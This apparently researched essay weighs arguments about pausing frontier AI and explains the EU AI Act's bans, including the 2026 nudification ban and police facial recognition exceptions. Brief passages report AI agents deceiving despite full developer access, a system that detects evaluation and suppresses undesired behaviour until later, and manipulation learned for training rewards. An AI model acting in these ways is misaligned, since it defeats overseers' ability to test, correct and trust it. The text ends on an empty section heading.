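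*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an analysis by Josh You for Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock of AI computing power grew at the same rate, it would be about 1.6 times larger (2.5^0.5) after a six-month pause, about 6 times larger after two years, and about 98 times larger (2.5^5) after five years. If developers then used the same share of the stock for their largest training run as before, that run could be 98 times larger after a five-year pause, a jump far greater than GPT-4's eightfold margin over the next largest model in 2023.

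Sales and stock grow at similar rates when growth is steady. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity, measured directly, grew 2.6-fold in a year. Emberson's estimate in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which goes back to 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023, is higher, at 3.3-fold a year. The higher rate makes little difference over a six-month pause, when the stock would grow 1.8-fold instead of 1.6-fold, but over five years the stock would grow about 390-fold instead of 98-fold.

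A six-month pause therefore creates almost no overhang, but a five-year pause might create an enormous one. This is a problem for people who think safety research needs decades, because a pause long enough to complete that research could also create an enormous overhang.

They have several replies. Companies would use the extra chips to run existing models rather than leave them idle. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. But owners can quickly move chips from serving customers to training, so using them this way makes an overhang less wasteful but not much smaller. Investors would also be unlikely to keep paying for 2.5-fold growth if nobody could build a better model to run on the new chips. The 98-fold figure is best read as an upper estimate for that growth rate.

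Governments could also raise the limit gradually, as Finke proposes, so that each new generation of models was only moderately larger than the last. After a five-year pause, a limit that rose 2.5-fold every six months would take another five years to catch up with a stock that was still growing 2.5-fold a year. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to such a schedule once countries outside the pause were catching up.

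The most direct way to limit a compute overhang is to freeze the supply of chips as well. A complete freeze would prevent the overhang altogether, but a partial one would do much less. If it stopped 90% of the chips that factories would otherwise have added, the stock would still grow almost 11-fold in five years. Belrose points out that hardware is politically harder to restrict than training, because the same kinds of chips go into consumer electronics and scientific computers. A freeze would also hurt everyone waiting for capacity to run today's models, which would increase the benefits forgone in the inequality above. It makes most sense for someone who wants a long pause and thinks the risk is high. For a pause of a few months, a freeze would do more harm than the overhang it prevented.

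### Better algorithms

Even a complete freeze on chips would not stop researchers from finding better ways to use them. As Finke notes, models would keep improving below a limit on training compute, as the Claude models of 2026 did below 10^26 FLOP. Some of this progress would appear as stronger models during the pause, and some only after the limit rose. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, the same chips could do 32 times as much after five years. Combined with a 98-fold larger stock of chips, that would be a jump of about 3,000-fold in effective compute.

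Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that the legal limit on compute should fall as algorithms improve. A law could do this, but a lower limit would affect more ordinary research and require inspectors to find smaller computers. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and by then nobody can govern them.

Grace argues that a measure can be worthwhile even if it does not stop everything. Limits on compute would still slow AI down if progress depends on both chips and ideas. But a government that imposed them would not know how much they had slowed progress, and a pause that looked complete on paper might give safety researchers much less time than its length suggested.

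### Losing the lead

A pause stops only the people who obey it, and Belrose fears that these would be the more careful ones. If a few Western countries paused, their least cautious researchers could work remotely for laboratories elsewhere, other governments would spend heavily on catching up, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. The people who cared least about safety would then be the first to build the most powerful systems.

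President Trump's version of the argument is about countries. He rejected the AI companies' call to slow down in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to Garekar.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Yet the best American models are only about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Finke. If China kept up its present speed, a six-month American pause would use up nearly all of that lead, and a one-year pause would put China ahead. China might slow down, since following a leader is easier than going first and China has far fewer chips, but a government could hardly count on this. Amodei also thinks that the lead limits how far the United States can slow down without China.

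Grace replies that being first is worth little if the system cannot be controlled. In one of Grace's models, a reckless opponent puts everything into speed, and unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. Safety is still the better choice because half of that work also makes the opponent's system safer, which outweighs the lost chance of winning. This result depends on the competitor using safety research done elsewhere. A competitor might well adopt published methods, but a country that distrusted its opponent could ignore them.

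Grace also points out that countries with very different politics have almost entirely given up human cloning and the genetic alteration of babies without a treaty requiring it. China jailed a scientist who had edited babies' genes. But cloning offers a government little military advantage, and Belrose expects AI to offer more than any weapon before it. On present figures, the objection is decisive against a long pause by the United States alone. It has much less force against a joint pause with China, provided each country can check on the other. How long such a pause could last is a question for the draft treaties.

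### Who would gain power

To enforce a pause, officials would need to know where AI chips are, monitor how people use them and punish violations, perhaps throughout the world. Belrose thinks a global body with such powers would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Bostrom warns that if a pause exempted national security work, frontier AI would move into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight.

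Finke cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a partial precedent. States that joined it accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. States had never voluntarily given an international body that much control, and the agency did not grow into a world government. AI would be harder to inspect without intruding on ordinary life, because so many people use the same chips.

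Governments can also stop AI models without a pause law. In June 2026, Garekar reports, the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export-control law, since the United States had no law on AI safety. A statute that set out who may order a halt, on what evidence and for how long might leave officials less room for abuse than they have now.

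Other critics worry about the power of companies. Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", an attempt by a leading company to secure its position with rules that hinder newcomers. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and concluded that their fears were a hoax. The two objections conflict, since the same rules can hardly both protect the companies from competition and bankrupt them. Sacks's objection applies best to licenses and audits, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A ceiling on training stops the leaders first and gives the rest time to catch up, as critics of the 2023 letter noticed. It would favor the leaders only if they could keep using models they had already built that exceeded the ceiling.

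### Overstated danger and resilience

If advanced AI is not very dangerous, a pause has drawbacks and hardly any benefits. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, dismisses the risks as overblown. So does Trump, who said that robots are not going to take over the world.

Belrose argues for optimism about alignment. Developers can see and adjust every connection in an AI model, which nobody can do with a human brain. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all of the model's internal numbers to improve its performance. Belrose argues that this would almost certainly remove a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan does nothing to improve the model's score. But the developers of the agents behind the recent hacks had full access to the models' internals, and this did not prevent the deception. Those incidents fall well short of a takeover, but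 they show that developers can have full access to a model's numbers without being able to control its behavior.

A more careful objection is that AI will transform society, but slowing it should not be the main defense. This argument goes back to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they think the pace of AI's effects will be limited more by how slowly people and organizations change than by what the models can do. They therefore argue that society's defenses should center on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, with alignment as only one defense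 among many. They think many who want to slow AI make the same mistake as the industry's leaders by assuming that a powerful enough model will overcome every obstacle.

They write that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but they disagree with people who treat it as the main safeguard or want to preserve things as they are.

Resilience helps no matter which country or company builds the next model, and it requires no agreement with China. But it takes time to build. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. Slow institutions evidently do not always slow adoption, and sometimes they delay only the safeguards. Society also cannot recover from extinction, so resilience answers that fear only if it prevents the catastrophe.

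If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions change slowly, a pause would also do less harm than Bostrom supposes. Hospitals, schools and companies need years to make good use of the models they already have, so a year without stronger ones would delay the benefits by much less than a year.

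## The uses the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, deals mainly with how people use AI, while the debate about a pause is mostly about systems that developers have yet to build. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Article 5 prohibits practices whose risk EU lawmakers consider unacceptable. High-risk systems are legal if they meet a long list of requirements. At the third level, companies must disclose their use of AI, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or by labeling deepfakes. Most systems fall into the minimal-risk level and face no such rules, though companies can adopt voluntary codes. General-purpose models have separate rules.

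Article 5 originally contained eight prohibitions, including one on live facial recognition by police. These took effect on February 2, 2025, and lawmakers added two more in July 2026. On February 4, 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation of the original eight in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines run to about 135 pages and are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national regulators rely on them, and most of what follows comes from them.

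### Who has to obey

Each ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, except that the facial recognition ban covers only use. Putting into service includes building a system for one's own use. The bans bind providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use one in their work. A provider in California has to comply if it offers the system in the EU or if people there use its output. A deployer who puts a system to a banned use, such as an employer who uses software to read the emotions of staff, breaks the law even if the provider's terms forbid that use.

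The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells the same facial recognition system to a spy agency and to the police still has to comply. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, but the Commission does not count crime as a personal purpose. The Act exempts open-source developers from many of its requirements, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5.

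### Manipulation and vulnerable people

The ban on harmful manipulation applies only if four conditions hold at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
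4. The resulting behavior causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's example of prohibited manipulation is a wellness chatbot that pushes users to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could give some of them heart attacks. The ban can apply even if the provider did not intend this, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earn it better scores in training. Ordinary persuasion remains legal. A chatbot that makes things up by accident is generally legal too, provided that its maker has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

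A second ban covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The other conditions are the same as for the general ban on manipulation, except that nobody has to show an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may have less of that ability to begin with. The Commission's example is an AI toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Extreme poverty counts as a vulnerability, and debt or migration status may, but loneliness does not because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploited lonely adults would therefore have to meet the stricter test of the general ban to be prohibited.

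Both bans depend on "significant harm", which the Act does not define. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. Serious injury qualifies, while bruises and brief discomfort normally do not. Psychological harm can qualify too, but it often builds up slowly from several causes. If a user becomes depressed after months with a chatbot, the provider can point to events in the user's life that it could not have foreseen. In Oxford CCAI's *Roundtable at 5Rights IGF Panel*, researchers on AI and children argue that effective protection requires a clearer account of both "vulnerabilities" and "significant harm".

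### Social scoring and crime prediction

The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to bad treatment that either occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior. The ban applies to businesses as well as governments. *Prohibited practices*, a summary of the guidelines by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the likelihood of fraud from unrelated data such as ethnic origin.

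Fraud detection itself remains legal, as do credit scores and insurance ratings that use relevant data for a legitimate purpose, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The welfare agency's mistake was its choice of data. An agency that looked for undeclared income would be much less likely to break the law. The cases in between are harder to judge, because a company can find a statistical link between almost any two things and then call the data relevant.

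Article 5 also prohibits systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based "solely" on profiling the person or assessing personality traits. Police could not, for instance, use facial features alone to predict who will riot or commit terrorism. The ban extends to private companies that assess such risks to meet a legal obligation, such as banks checking for money laundering.

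Because of the word "solely", police may still use AI to support a human assessment that rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Such a system counts as high-risk instead of prohibited. How much the human assessment protects a suspect depends on whether the officer defers to the computer's score. The ban also doesn't cover systems that assess companies, predict administrative offenses, or predict where crimes will happen, although predictions about places can lead to more police checks on everyone who lives there. Denmark, which has an opt-out from some EU justice rules, may decide not to apply the ban fully to its police.

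### Faces and sensitive traits

Companies may not build or expand a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping, which means using software to collect face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The Commission's example is a tool that gathers several billion faces from social media. The ban applies even if facial recognition is only one of the database's purposes, and even if the tool respects websites' requests not to copy their content. Posting a photo of oneself does not count as agreeing to be in such a database.

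The ban on untargeted scraping of facial images for facial recognition databases does not cover searches for a particular person or, as the law firm Wiggin notes, the scraping of other biometric data such as voice samples. It also does not cover image collections that developers use to train AI models without identifying anyone. A company may therefore scrape billions of photos to train an image generator, if data protection and copyright law allow it.

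A separate ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to sort individual people by race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. For example, a social media platform may not guess users' sexual orientation from their photos to choose their advertisements. The list does not include age or gender, so this ban does not stop an advertising screen from reacting to them. It also does not cover the labeling of lawfully acquired biometric data, or systems that classify a crowd as a whole rather than the individuals in it.

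### Emotions, and the case of the call center

The last of the original bans in this group covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the system causes no harm. Suppose a call center buys software that flags when a speaker on a call sounds angry.

Using the software on staff meets every condition for the prohibition. The call center uses an AI system to infer emotions from voices, which are biometric data, and the people concerned are at work. The Commission interprets the workplace broadly to include online workplaces and the whole employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Higher productivity is neither a medical nor a safety reason, so the use is illegal. The guidelines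 give almost exactly this example.

Applied to customers, the same software passes. It still infers emotions from voices, but the customers are not there as workers. Small changes to the system or its purpose can also alter the result for staff:

| What the call center does | Result under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| Tracks employees' anger from their voices | Prohibited |
| Uses the results only for employees' personal training and keeps them from HR | Allowed |
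| Infers employees' emotions from written messages | Allowed, because text is not biometric data |
| Detects employees' fatigue | Allowed, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Tracks customers' anger from their voices | Allowed, but high-risk |

HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* describes the exception for training, and *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, by the law firm CMS, describes those for text and fatigue. The last row is the prohibition's weakest point, because a manager who learns which employees' customers get angry has a measure of those employees' work, even though no software has read the employees' own emotions. The requirements for high-risk systems could limit such uses, but they will not apply until December 2027.

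Other laws still cover the customers, including data protection law, which applies in full alongside the Act. UC3M's *Analysis of legal and employment implications of automated emotion recognition systems* describes a case that Hungary's data protection authority decided in February 2022, three years before the Act's ban took effect. A bank had used AI to assess the emotions of customers and employees in order to handle complaints, monitor call quality and make its staff more efficient.

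### Too narrow or too vague

Civil society groups object that some practices the Act leaves legal are as bad as those it bans. EPIC, an American privacy group, told the Dutch data protection authority that emotion recognition rests on two heavily criticized assumptions: that particular facial expressions correspond closely to particular emotions, and that they do so in every culture. EPIC also considers the tools biased and ineffective. EU lawmakers share some of these doubts, since the Act's preamble mentions "serious concerns" about the technology's reliability. Yet the Act generally bans using it on employees while allowing its use on customers, even though software that misreads one group will also misread the other.

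Lawmakers limited the ban on emotion recognition to work and education because of the imbalance of power there. An employee can hardly refuse the employer's software, while a customer can often go to another company. This limit is reasonable if the main danger is coercion, although a customer who has to call the only local electricity supplier has little choice either. It is much less convincing if the main problem is that the technology does not work.

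*AI Act in practice*, from the German technology news site heise online, reports that undefined terms and wording open to interpretation leave companies and public authorities unsure which practices the Act prohibits and which it only treats as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines reduce this uncertainty with dozens of examples, but the Commission warns that each case needs its own assessment.

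The Commission's main concession to companies is that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the highest fines. A narrow interpretation also widens the gaps that worry civil society. The complaints from companies and civil society overlap most in the bans on manipulation and exploitation, which depend on "significant harm". That term gives companies no clear line before they release a product and leaves victims with a lot to prove afterward. The emotion ban is clearer because it depends on where people are, but for the same reason it covers fewer people.

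### The 2026 ban on nudification apps and child abuse material

In 2026 lawmakers added to the list for the first time, banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the bans followed global outrage over non-consensual nudes from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Apps that "undress" people in photos had already spread widely. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the members in charge of the bill, said that the victims are "overwhelmingly women".

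Lawmakers could act fast because a suitable bill was already before them. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the AI Act, on November 19, 2025. Member states and members of Parliament pressed for the new bans, and negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. The member states' governments gave final approval on June 29, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). The law, which also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, entered into force on July 27, just over eight months after the Commission's proposal. The two bans have applied since December 2.

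The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out two bans. The first covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons, or edits, such as a new background, that do not increase the exposure. A fake photo of a real person in a bikini is also outside the ban if it reveals no intimate parts and depicts no sexual activity, even if the person finds it humiliating. The second ban covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images, regardless of consent. However, police may generate such material for investigations where national law allows, and testers may do so to check whether a system complies.

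The rules for providers and users differ. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A provider breaks it in either of two cases:

- The system is intended to make such material.
- Making it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

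The second case covers general-purpose image generators and chatbots that will undress people in images on request, as well as apps that advertise nudification. A provider can sell a general-purpose system of this kind in the EU only if it has adequate safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse or filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce it. When users find a way around them, the provider has to respond.

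That is easier for a company that runs the model on its own servers than for one that has published the weights. EU lawmakers accept this difference and ask for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. If someone has to retrain an open model substantially before it can make nude images, the original developer is probably not in breach. The person who then uses it for that purpose can still break the law.

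### Fines and enforcement

A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could therefore be fined 700 million. EU institutions can be fined up to 1.5 million euros, and each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, and how much. That decision matters for the bans on social scoring and crime prediction, because the offender may well be a welfare agency or a police force.

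National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe products, enforce most of the bans. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may file a complaint, and the authorities can also act on their own initiative. If a case affects several countries, the authority informs the other countries and the Commission, and the Commission decides whether the practice is prohibited. This is meant to keep a system from being legal in one member state and illegal in another.

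The 2026 amendment gave more of this work to the AI Office, part of the Commission. With some exceptions, the Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It would therefore normally supervise chatbots such as Grok, which prompted the new ban. If a national authority asks the Office to act on such a system, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Fake nudes can keep spreading online during that time, but victims may also have remedies under national law, and prosecutors can use criminal law.

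Enforcement has started slowly. The bans applied from February 2025, but fines became possible only on August 2, 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their authorities. In the 2026 amendment, EU lawmakers still mentioned delays in setting up those authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the arrangement "highly fragmented and decentralized". The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act more broadly on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Regulators have thus been able to impose fines under Article 5 for only sixteen months, and have been able to fine nudification apps only since this week.

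### No ban on more capable models

Each of the ten bans covers a use of AI or a kind of system, and none forbids training a more capable model. The Future of Privacy Forum says the Act prohibits uses and practices of technology rather than the technology itself. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service. Even the ban on nudification lets developers build the ability to generate nudified images, as long as they prevent its abuse once the system is available.

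The European Commission's guidelines describe a case that would worry many supporters of a pause, in which an AI system learns to recognize when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behavior and resumes it afterward. The Commission considers such deception particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight. Yet Article 5 would forbid the system only after someone had released it or put it to use, and only if it was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A laboratory could keep training it and make it more capable. A laboratory outside the EU could also use it to help build the next system, as long as the output stayed outside the EU.

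## The EU ban on live facial recognition by police, and its exceptions

The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, but unlike with the other prohibitions in Article 5, each member state can pass a law permitting some of the banned uses. The Act's term is "real-time remote biometric identification", which in practice mostly means facial recognition but also covers systems that recognize people by their voice or the way they walk.

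### What counts as live identification

A remote identification system compares people with a database, usually from a distance and without their active involvement. A camera on the ceiling of a metro station can do this to everyone who passes. Verification is a one-to-one check, as when an airport gate compares a traveler's face with their passport photo. The ban does not apply to verification because the traveler knowingly steps up to the camera and the gate does not search for anyone else.

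Whether the ban applies also depends on when police identify people. Police who screen concertgoers as they arrive are identifying them live. If someone commits an assault at the concert and police search the recording afterward, that is "post" identification, which Article 5 does not forbid. The Act sets no minimum delay. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place, and a short pause added to get around the ban doesn't count.

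Publicly accessible spaces include shops, stadiums and ticketed events, but not websites, prisons or border checkpoints. Most of these examples come from the Commission's guidelines:

| Use | Result under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| A shopping mall looks for shoplifters live, on its own behalf | Outside the ban, because this is not law enforcement |
| The mall does the same on behalf of the police | Prohibited |
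| Police look live for a burglar near the scene of the crime | Prohibited, because burglary is not on the Act's list of crimes |
| Police scan a festival for anyone with an outstanding warrant | Prohibited, because the search has no specific target |
| Police scan the festival for one wanted drug trafficker they expect there | Can be legal, if national law provides for it |

Other laws may still forbid uses of facial recognition that Article 5 allows. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, formally warned a supermarket that had used live facial recognition against shoplifters.

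### From the first draft to the 2023 compromise

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned police from using live identification except to find a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or locate a suspect in a serious crime. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a full ban on real-time use, but the member states' governments wanted more freedom for the police. *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, describes a bargain that Parliament was considering that autumn, in which it would accept limited live use in exchange for concessions elsewhere in the Act.

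Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks. According to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*, police could use live facial recognition with court approval, at limited times and places, and for a strictly defined list of crimes. Parliament had given up its full ban, but the exceptions were narrower than in the 2021 proposal. That proposal covered suspects in 32 kinds of offense with a maximum sentence of at least three years, while the final law covers 16 kinds with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

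### How police can use an exception

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act permits live identification only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing persons or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
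- to locate or identify a suspect or offender in one of the 16 listed crimes, which include murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery

Having such a purpose is only the start. A lawful search normally requires all of these steps:

1. The member state passes a law that specifies which purposes and crimes it accepts and how police obtain approval. It must notify the Commission within 30 days. Without a national law, live use is illegal.
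2. The police assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, including whether a less intrusive method would do.
3. They register the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public.
4. A court or an independent authority approves each use. It has to limit the period, the area and the people concerned to what is strictly necessary.
5. Officers check any match. They may not arrest someone, for example, on the strength of the computer's output alone.
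6. The police notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. Those authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures.

In an emergency, police can start using live facial recognition without approval if getting it first is effectively impossible. They have to apply within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may also register the system late, but they must still complete the impact assessment first. The 24-hour rule offers less protection at a demonstration than in a kidnapping that lasts for days, because a refusal the next morning would come after the demonstrators had gone home.

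A stricter check on matches, by two trained people working separately, is among the requirements for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet.

### Sweden and Germany

At least two member states have passed laws to use the exceptions. Sweden's took effect on July 1, 2026. According to the Swedish parliament's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, the law allows searches for victims of certain crimes, people about to commit a serious and dangerous crime, and suspects or convicted offenders whose crimes can carry four years or more in prison. A court or a prosecutor can issue the permit. Letting prosecutors do so could conflict with the AI Act, because the Commission, relying on a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, doubts that a prosecutor who supervises the police's work is independent enough to approve a search.

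In July 2026 the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, approved live facial recognition for the federal police, but too few members were present for the required majority, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*. The Bundestag voted again on September 25, this time with the required majority, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, also agreed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The law applies to urgent danger to the state or to an individual. Danger to the state is not itself one of the three purposes in the AI Act, and national law cannot add a fourth, so police would also have to show, for instance, a threat to life or the threat of a terrorist attack.

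The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to vary by country. Criminal sentences differ, so an offense may justify a live facial recognition search in one country but not in a neighboring one. Ireland and Denmark can also opt out of the ban.

### Hungary's law on banned marches

On March 18, 2025, six weeks after the EU ban took effect, Hungary's parliament outlawed Pride marches, the annual demonstrations for LGBTQ+ rights, and made taking part in a banned march a misdemeanor punishable by a fine. It also let police use facial recognition for all misdemeanors; previously they could use it only for those that carried detention, according to CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*. Misdemeanors include jaywalking, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*.

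Whether Hungary's police would break the AI Act depended largely on when they compared the faces. Attending a banned march is not one of the 16 listed crimes, so scanning the marchers live to fine them would be illegal, but searching the footage a week later would not violate Article 5. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not apply in a very similar case, where police use recorded street footage to identify the organizer of an unannounced protest. That example is based on *Glukhin v. Russia*, a 2023 case in which the European Court of Human Rights found the use of facial recognition against a protester disproportionate. The police could therefore have complied with Article 5 and still violated human rights law.

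A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. More than 40 organizations asked the Commission to investigate. One was the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which gives its account in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*. ECNL and three other groups had concluded that the Hungarian law probably violated the AI Act. Observers saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 marches in Budapest and Pécs, but this is weak evidence of a violation because the vans could have been recording for later use rather than scanning live.

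Pressure on Hungary's law eventually came from an election and a court ruling on a different law. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026, and days later the Court of Justice struck down a 2021 anti-LGBTQ law, the Washington Blade reports. In June, prosecutors dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor for organizing the 2025 Pride march. The police had banned the march under rules that violated EU law, so organizing it was no longer a crime, according to HVG's *Ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergely ellen a Pride megszervezése miatt* (2026). In October, lawmakers voted to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026).

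The court's ruling did not settle whether the 2025 facial recognition rules complied with the AI Act. A year after the rules were adopted, ECNL wrote that they still threatened Hungarians' rights. At about the same time, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, against Hungary or anyone else.

### The police case and the civil liberties case

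The argument for live identification is that searching recordings afterwards may be too slow to stop a kidnapper driving a child across the country or an attacker escaping by train. Sweden's justice minister argued that "the police must have access to effective tools" against gangs, as reported in Reuters' *Swedish government proposes bill to allow police to use AI face-recognition* (2025). Gang shootings there killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 in three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. Those figures show how serious the problem is, but not how many shootings live facial recognition would have prevented.

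Civil liberties groups reply that a tool for rare emergencies requires cameras that are ready all the time. The Commission's guidelines allow police to install cameras capable of facial recognition near places of worship, gay bars and doctors' offices, as long as they do not use them for indiscriminate identification. A future government would only have to change or ignore the law to start using them that way. Supporters can point to the required court order and the limits on time and place, but these safeguards work well only where courts are independent.

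The Act's preamble acknowledges that people who expect cameras to identify them may also stay away from protests. Yet ECNL estimates that a record 200,000 to 300,000 people joined the 2025 march in Budapest. That is some evidence against a strong deterrent effect, but the march had also become a protest against the government, and nobody can count the people who stayed home.

Errors are a further objection. Suppose police scan a crowd of 250,000, about the size of that march, for 1,000 wanted people, and the system wrongly matches two different faces once in every million comparisons. Then:

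false matches = people scanned × faces on the watchlist × error rate = 250,000 × 1,000 × 0.000001 = 250

If ten of the wanted people were in the crowd and the system found them all, only 10 of its 260 alerts, about 4%, would be correct. Opponents use this kind of calculation to show that even a very accurate system can send police mostly after innocent people.

Supporters can use the same formula to show that requiring a specific target protects people from errors as well as from mass surveillance. If police look for one person instead of 1,000, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.25, and an officer can easily check a single alert. But even a search without errors scans everyone who walks past. Error rates also vary with the camera, the lighting and the people in the crowd. The preamble warns of biased results by age, ethnicity, race, sex and disability, so the error rate for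 some groups may be much higher than the average.

Rights groups think the exceptions weaken the ban, as Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports. But member states can restore restrictions that Parliament gave up. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from the digital rights network EDRi, points out that these countries may ban live identification completely, extend the ban to private companies and forbid identification from recorded footage.

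### National security and the reach of a ban

The Act's exclusion for national security depends on the purpose of a system, not on who operates it. An intelligence agency, or a private company it hires, can scan a crowd live to gather intelligence without following any of the six steps. Police must follow them when preventing or investigating crimes, even crimes that threaten public security.

Police need approval to use live facial recognition against terrorism, but terrorism is also the Court of Justice's main example of a threat to national security. A government could therefore avoid the Act's checks by giving the job to its intelligence service. It can't avoid them merely by calling police work national security, because the court has held that invoking national security does not by itself release a state from EU law. If the police later use the intelligence service's system to solve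 crimes, the Act applies to that use.

Exceptions also make a ban harder to enforce. Under Parliament's 2023 version, a journalist could have proved a violation by showing that police had scanned a street live. Under the final law, the journalist would also need to know the purpose, the target and whether a judge had agreed, and much of that information is secret. A ban on training frontier models would face the same problem if it exempted national security, because inspectors who found a large training run would have to establish whom it was for before calling it a violation.

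## The EU's high-risk tier and its postponement

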